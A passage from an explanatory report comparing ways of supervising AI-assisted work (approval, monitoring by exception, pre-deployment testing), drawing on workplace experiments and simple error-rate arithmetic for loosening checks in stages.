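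Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that, for important decisions, a system show the exact passages behind its claims and reviewers justify their decisions in their own words. A link to a source is more useful than a general explanation if the reviewer opens it and verifies a particular claim.

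## What is gained and lost when control is loosened?

A product developer who writes a proposal with a chatbot may never submit anything for approval. She asks for ten ideas, combines two and writes a first page. The AI suggests changes and drafts a second page, which she cuts by half. She finds mistakes mainly by working with the text. For example, if the AI has made up the market size, she may notice when she tries to calculate sales from it.

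In flexible collaboration, people and AI trade drafts and shift roles during the task, and people check the work as they use it instead of at a set approval step. This is looser than prior approval because no rule requires anyone to check a particular sentence before others rely on it, though the person may still do a great deal of work. Researchers have measured how good the results are, but seldom how many errors get through.

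### One person with AI against a team of two

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. The later journal version covers 791 employees, who spent a day in mid-2024 developing ideas for real business needs. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs of one technical and one commercial employee, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Experts scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

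| Who wrote the proposal | Quality compared with one person without AI (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Two people without AI | +0.24 |
| One person with AI | +0.37 |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. A gain of 0.37 standard deviations would lift an average proposal from the 50th percentile to about the 64th. With AI, technical staff working alone no longer proposed more technical solutions than commercial staff did. Pairs with AI had about a 15% chance of producing a proposal in the top tenth, compared with 6% for people working alone without it, but giving AI to a pair did not significantly raise its average score.

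Some of the gain may reflect presentation. People working alone wrote about 380 words without AI and 890 with it, and the experts may have been impressed by the extra detail.

AI also seems to have made people worse at judging their own ideas. Each person or pair had to produce five ideas and develop one. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50% of the time, while individuals and pairs with AI did so about 37% of the time. Choosing at random would give 20%. The ideas that AI users chose were still better on average, because AI had improved all five. *The Cybernetic Teammate* suggests that the chatbot's agreeable tone may have weakened people's judgement, or that they may have thought less deeply about ideas they developed with AI, but the experiment did not test either explanation.

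No participant needed a manager's approval, with or without AI, so the experiment shows what AI can add to flexible work but not what happens when an organisation removes a check.

### A task that AI made worse

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) found that AI can also lower the quality of work, in a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. But AI helped the roughly half of them who developed a new shoe for a neglected market. In that group, consultants with GPT-4 completed about 12% more of the 18 subtasks, worked 25% faster and received quality scores about a third higher than those without it.

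The other half advised a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential. The right answer depended on details in interview notes, although the spreadsheet looked complete. Of the consultants working without AI, 84.5% got it right, compared with 70.6% of those with AI and 60% of those with AI and a short introduction to writing prompts. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but the drop from 84.5% could not. According to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), the consultants failed because they relied too much on the AI, not because they misunderstood the task.

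The researchers designed the case to be hard for GPT-4, so the result does not show how often AI misleads consultants. Current models might solve it easily. But AI probably still has what the researchers call a "jagged frontier", doing well at one task and badly at another that looks equally hard to a person. As models improve, the weak spots move, and users have to find them again.

AI also made wrong answers more persuasive. Graders who did not know the right answer rated each recommendation's coherence from 1 to 10. Among consultants who got the case wrong, those with AI scored roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than those without. A manager who judged the recommendation by how well it read could easily approve the wrong brand. She would be more likely to catch the mistake if she asked which interview supported the recommendation.

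### Better stories that are more alike

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an experiment in which 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories. Some writers could request up to five ideas from GPT-4, and readers rated their stories 8.1% more novel and 9.0% more useful (suited to their audience and promising as a book) than those of writers without AI. The least creative writers gained most, and the most creative hardly gained at all. But stories by writers with access to AI ideas resembled each other more, so readers got less variety even though each writer had a reason to use AI.

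*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) lists similar findings for essays and brainstorming, but *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) cautions that some of this evidence comes from a study that was designed to measure individual creativity and used everyday tasks, such as thinking of gifts.

People who edit AI drafts can restore much of the variety the drafts lack. For *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) had 200 people write short stories and 400 write sales pitches for a camera. Half of them could use GPT-5 mini as they liked. Its complete drafts were very similar, and several stories began with "I woke up". Most people changed these drafts, and their final texts were much more varied, though still less varied than those of people who wrote alone.

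Rewarding people for originality instead of technical quality made the AI-assisted pitches more varied but modestly reduced their technical quality. The stories also became more varied, but that could have been due to chance. People with more AI experience relied on AI more and wrote more similar texts. A company that wants variety therefore cannot count on its most experienced AI users to provide it, but it can reward originality.

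None of these studies compared approval with freer collaboration, but *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2026) came closer. In that study, 285 students each wrote a 1,000-word story without AI one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 the next, under one of three randomly assigned arrangements.

| Arrangement | The student's part | Similarity between stories (0 to 1) |
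|---|---|---|
| Approval only | Accepts or rejects the AI's ideas, outline and text | 0.779 |
| Shared throughout | Works with the AI at every stage | 0.743 |
| Student plans | Produces the idea and outline, then accepts or rejects the AI's text | 0.710 |
| No AI (first day) | Writes everything | 0.647 |

The three arrangements with AI took about the same time. When students could only approve or reject the AI's work, story quality was 0.43 points lower on a seven-point scale than when they shared the work with it. Quality was also lower than when students planned the stories, but that difference could be due to chance. Students who could only approve or reject were less satisfied and less proud of their stories. Being able to reject everything did not make up for having no part in the ideas.

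This is limited evidence for flexible collaboration. The researchers barred the approval-only group from contributing ideas, which is stricter than most workplaces would be, and the model they used is now very old. They also measured how good a story seemed, not whether it contained false claims, so an approval step could still be worthwhile for a news article. Hosanagar and Ahn accept that approval-only oversight may suit routine work. According to *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), most other research keeps a person in charge of the whole text, so less is known about work in which AI does most of the steps.

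### The costs of strict control

Approval delays add up quickly when a task involves many exchanges. The story writers in Jo and Raghavan's experiment sent the AI an average of 3.6 requests in about 20 minutes of writing. If each answer had to wait an hour for approval, the story would take almost four hours. Approving only the final version would add one hour. It therefore makes sense to check only the finished work, unless an earlier step, such as sending an email or deleting a file, could do harm by itself.

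Reviewers' workload can grow even if the number of documents stays the same, if AI makes them longer. At 200 words a minute, a manager could read 60 of the shorter Procter & Gamble proposals in just under two hours. Sixty of the longer ones written with AI would take almost four and a half hours. If she has only two hours, she must skim, leave some unread or make everyone wait.

Strict rules also give staff a reason to use AI without telling their managers. For example, employees might write 100 drafts a week with AI but declare only 60 because approval takes days. If reviewers check all 60 and catch 70% of the errors in them, they catch 42% of all errors, assuming errors are equally common in the hidden drafts. If a quicker process led staff to declare 95 drafts and reviewers checked two-thirds of them, they would catch about 44% of all errors with almost the same number of reviews. Managers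 would also know where staff were using AI.

These figures are invented, and hidden use is hard to measure because surveys depend on people admitting to it. But a ban does not always prevent people from using AI. A freelance writer for King Features used AI for the summer reading list even though the company had a policy against AI-created content.

### The costs of loose control

When people check an AI's work only by using it, they may find an error only after it has spread. Suppose an AI invents a market size that ends up in a shared product plan. Five colleagues use the plan one after another, for tasks such as setting a budget or placing a factory order, and each has a 20% chance of noticing the mistake. The chance that all five miss it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The team will probably find the error, but by then several documents may depend on it, and somebody has to trace and correct them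 all. Correcting the plan also won't recover any money the factory has already spent on material.

The colleagues may also do worse than this calculation suggests, because the chances are not independent. Once the number appears in a budget from the finance department, the next reader has more reason to trust it.

Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. After twenty exchanges, a developer may not remember whether a market-size figure came from her, her colleague or the AI. Many Procter & Gamble employees kept more than 75% of the AI's sentences in their proposals, while others kept none, so readers can't reliably tell from the finished text who contributed what. An organisation can make one person answerable for the final document, which gives that person a reason to check it. But without enough time to check, that person will only take the blame for any errors.

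Records can help people find the source of an error. Jo and Raghavan saved every conversation with the AI and a copy of each text every five seconds, so they could trace how a draft developed. A company could do the same, but employees might reasonably object to such close surveillance, and some would switch to a private chatbot. Keeping only the conversation and the main drafts would usually be enough.

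Loosening control can also leave people unable to take over when the AI fails. Suppose ten caseworkers each handled 20 files a day before AI and now handle 100 with it. If the system stops, they can process at most 200 of the day's 1,000 files, and perhaps fewer, because they may have lost some skill. Jo and Raghavan cite earlier work suggesting that AI can improve creative results in the short term but weaken people's own performance once it is gone. Regular practice without AI would help maintain skill, but dealing with the missing capacity would require spare staff or a plan for postponing less urgent cases.

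### Three positions on supervision

People who accept all these drawbacks can still disagree about which form of oversight is best. For example, an insurer's AI might assess 1,000 claims a day and propose refusing 100 of them.

One position is that a person should approve every consequential output, which here means all 100 refusals. The main argument is that this review protects the individual customer. A claims handler may notice that the AI has misread a date and can stop the refusal before the customer goes without money for a new roof. She can also catch errors nobody thought to test for. The insurer doesn't need to know the AI's error rate beforehand. Reading files regularly also helps her keep the skill to take over from the AI.

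The main objection to requiring human approval is that it may add little except delay. In the meta-analysis of human-AI combinations, adding a person made the results worse on average when the AI alone was better than the person alone. The insurer also has to decide which decisions are consequential enough to need approval. If only refusals count, nobody will notice when the AI pays a customer half of what they are owed.

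A second approach is to supervise by exception, where the AI decides ordinary claims, staff handle the ones it flags, and a team monitors the overall figures. The best argument for it is that staff have limited attention and a person reading one file at a time can't see patterns. If refusals double in one town after a software update, the monitoring team may notice within a day, while ten handlers who each see a few of the cases may not notice at all. Staff can also spend an hour on a difficult claim instead of two minutes on each of thirty easy ones.

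But supervision by exception depends on the cases that need review standing out. The consultants' wrong recommendations would have been hard to flag, because AI had made them more coherent. Monitoring also needs an independent way to tell whether outputs are correct. If the AI wrongly refuses 5% of claims from the first day, the figures may look stable. Checking a random sample of unflagged cases reduces this problem, but it means people still review some ordinary outputs.

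The third position is to test the system thoroughly and then stop checking individual outputs. Nobody approves each action of a car's anti-lock brakes, because engineers have tested them and a driver could not react in time. The insurer could run its AI on 10,000 past refusals overnight, while handlers who review 100 a day would need 100 working days to review the same number. Testers can include rare and difficult cases, measure differences between groups of customers, and have errors fixed before they harm anyone. If the AI then proves more accurate than the handlers, having them review its decisions may do more harm than good.

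However, a test covers only what the testers included. Boston Consulting Group's shoe project and brand case were similarly complex, but a test on the first would have been a badly misleading guide to the second. Past claims may also contain the insurer's mistakes, so an AI that agrees with them could repeat those mistakes.

The choice between testing, monitoring and approval depends largely on how an organisation would discover serious errors. Thorough testing is most convincing when the task is stable and the right answer is known. Monitoring works best when errors form patterns and the organisation can reverse them. Human approval is most useful when a single error does lasting harm and a person can recognise it from the file. An insurer could reasonably combine all three, for example by testing each new version, monitoring payments and having a person approve refusals above a certain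 amount.

### Staged loosening in numbers

When an organisation loosens control in stages, as in Utah's trial of prescription renewals, how far it can safely reduce its checks depends on how much it can conclude from a clean record.

If 300 checks find no serious errors, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%. A system with a true rate of 1% would pass all 300 checks only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), and a system with a higher rate would do so even less often. More generally, after n checks without an error, the upper limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

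| Checks without a serious error | Upper limit on the true rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% |

The rule holds only if reviewers recognise every serious error. If they catch only 60%, a clean record of 300 shows only that the true rate of serious errors is below about 1.7%. Even if they catch them all, a single error among the 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. The organisation should also decide in advance what it will do after an error. A system with a true rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing one batch of 300, but about a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts if managers keep starting new batches until one is clean.

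A hypothetical mail-order company uses an AI to write 100 replies to complaints a day. Each reply takes six minutes to review. The company moves to the second stage after 300 clean checks and to the third after 3,000. The last two columns show what happens if the rate of serious errors later rises to 2%, assuming that reviewers recognise every error they see.

| Stage | What people check | Review time a day | Average time until they see an error | Faulty replies sent by then |
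|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 100, before sending | 10 hours | Half a day | None |
| 2 | A random 20, before sending | 2 hours | 2.5 days | About 4 |
| 3 | A random 5, after sending | 30 minutes | 10 days | About 20 |

The first stage takes three days, but the second takes 135 working days because reviewers see only 20 replies a day. Moving to the third stage saves another hour and a half a day, but the company will take longer to notice if replies get worse, and about 20 customers may receive a faulty reply before it does. Whether the time saved justifies that risk depends on how much harm a faulty reply can do.

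As with Utah's renewals, the company should return to an earlier stage after a major update, because the 3,000 checks covered a model it no longer uses. Running the old complaints through the new model is an easy first test, but it doesn't show how the model will handle new ones.

The task can change even if the model stays the same. Suppose 290 of the first 300 replies concerned late parcels and ten concerned injuries from a faulty heater. The combined record suggests an error rate below 1%, but the ten injury replies alone only rule out a rate above about 26%. If the heater sells well and injury complaints become common, the company will be relying on a record made up almost entirely of replies about late parcels. It should count each kind of complaint separately and keep approving the replies about injuries.

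Whether a reliable 1% limit on serious errors is good enough depends on the harm each error could do. If an agency publishes 1,000 online adverts and ten have a serious fault, such as a wrong price, correcting them might cost $500 each, or $5,000 in all. The agency could sensibly accept that to avoid reviewing the other 990. But ten serious errors in 1,000 prescriptions could mean ten patients taking a drug that might kill them.

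A clean record cannot realistically provide enough evidence to justify loosening control where errors would be very dangerous. To show that fewer than one prescription in 100,000 contained a fatal mistake, doctors would have to check about 300,000 without finding one. At two minutes each, that would take 10,000 hours, and a new model could make the result obsolete before they finished. A clinic would do better to keep requiring human approval before the most dangerous drugs are prescribed, and to use separate software that blocks known harmful combinations whatever the AI recommends.
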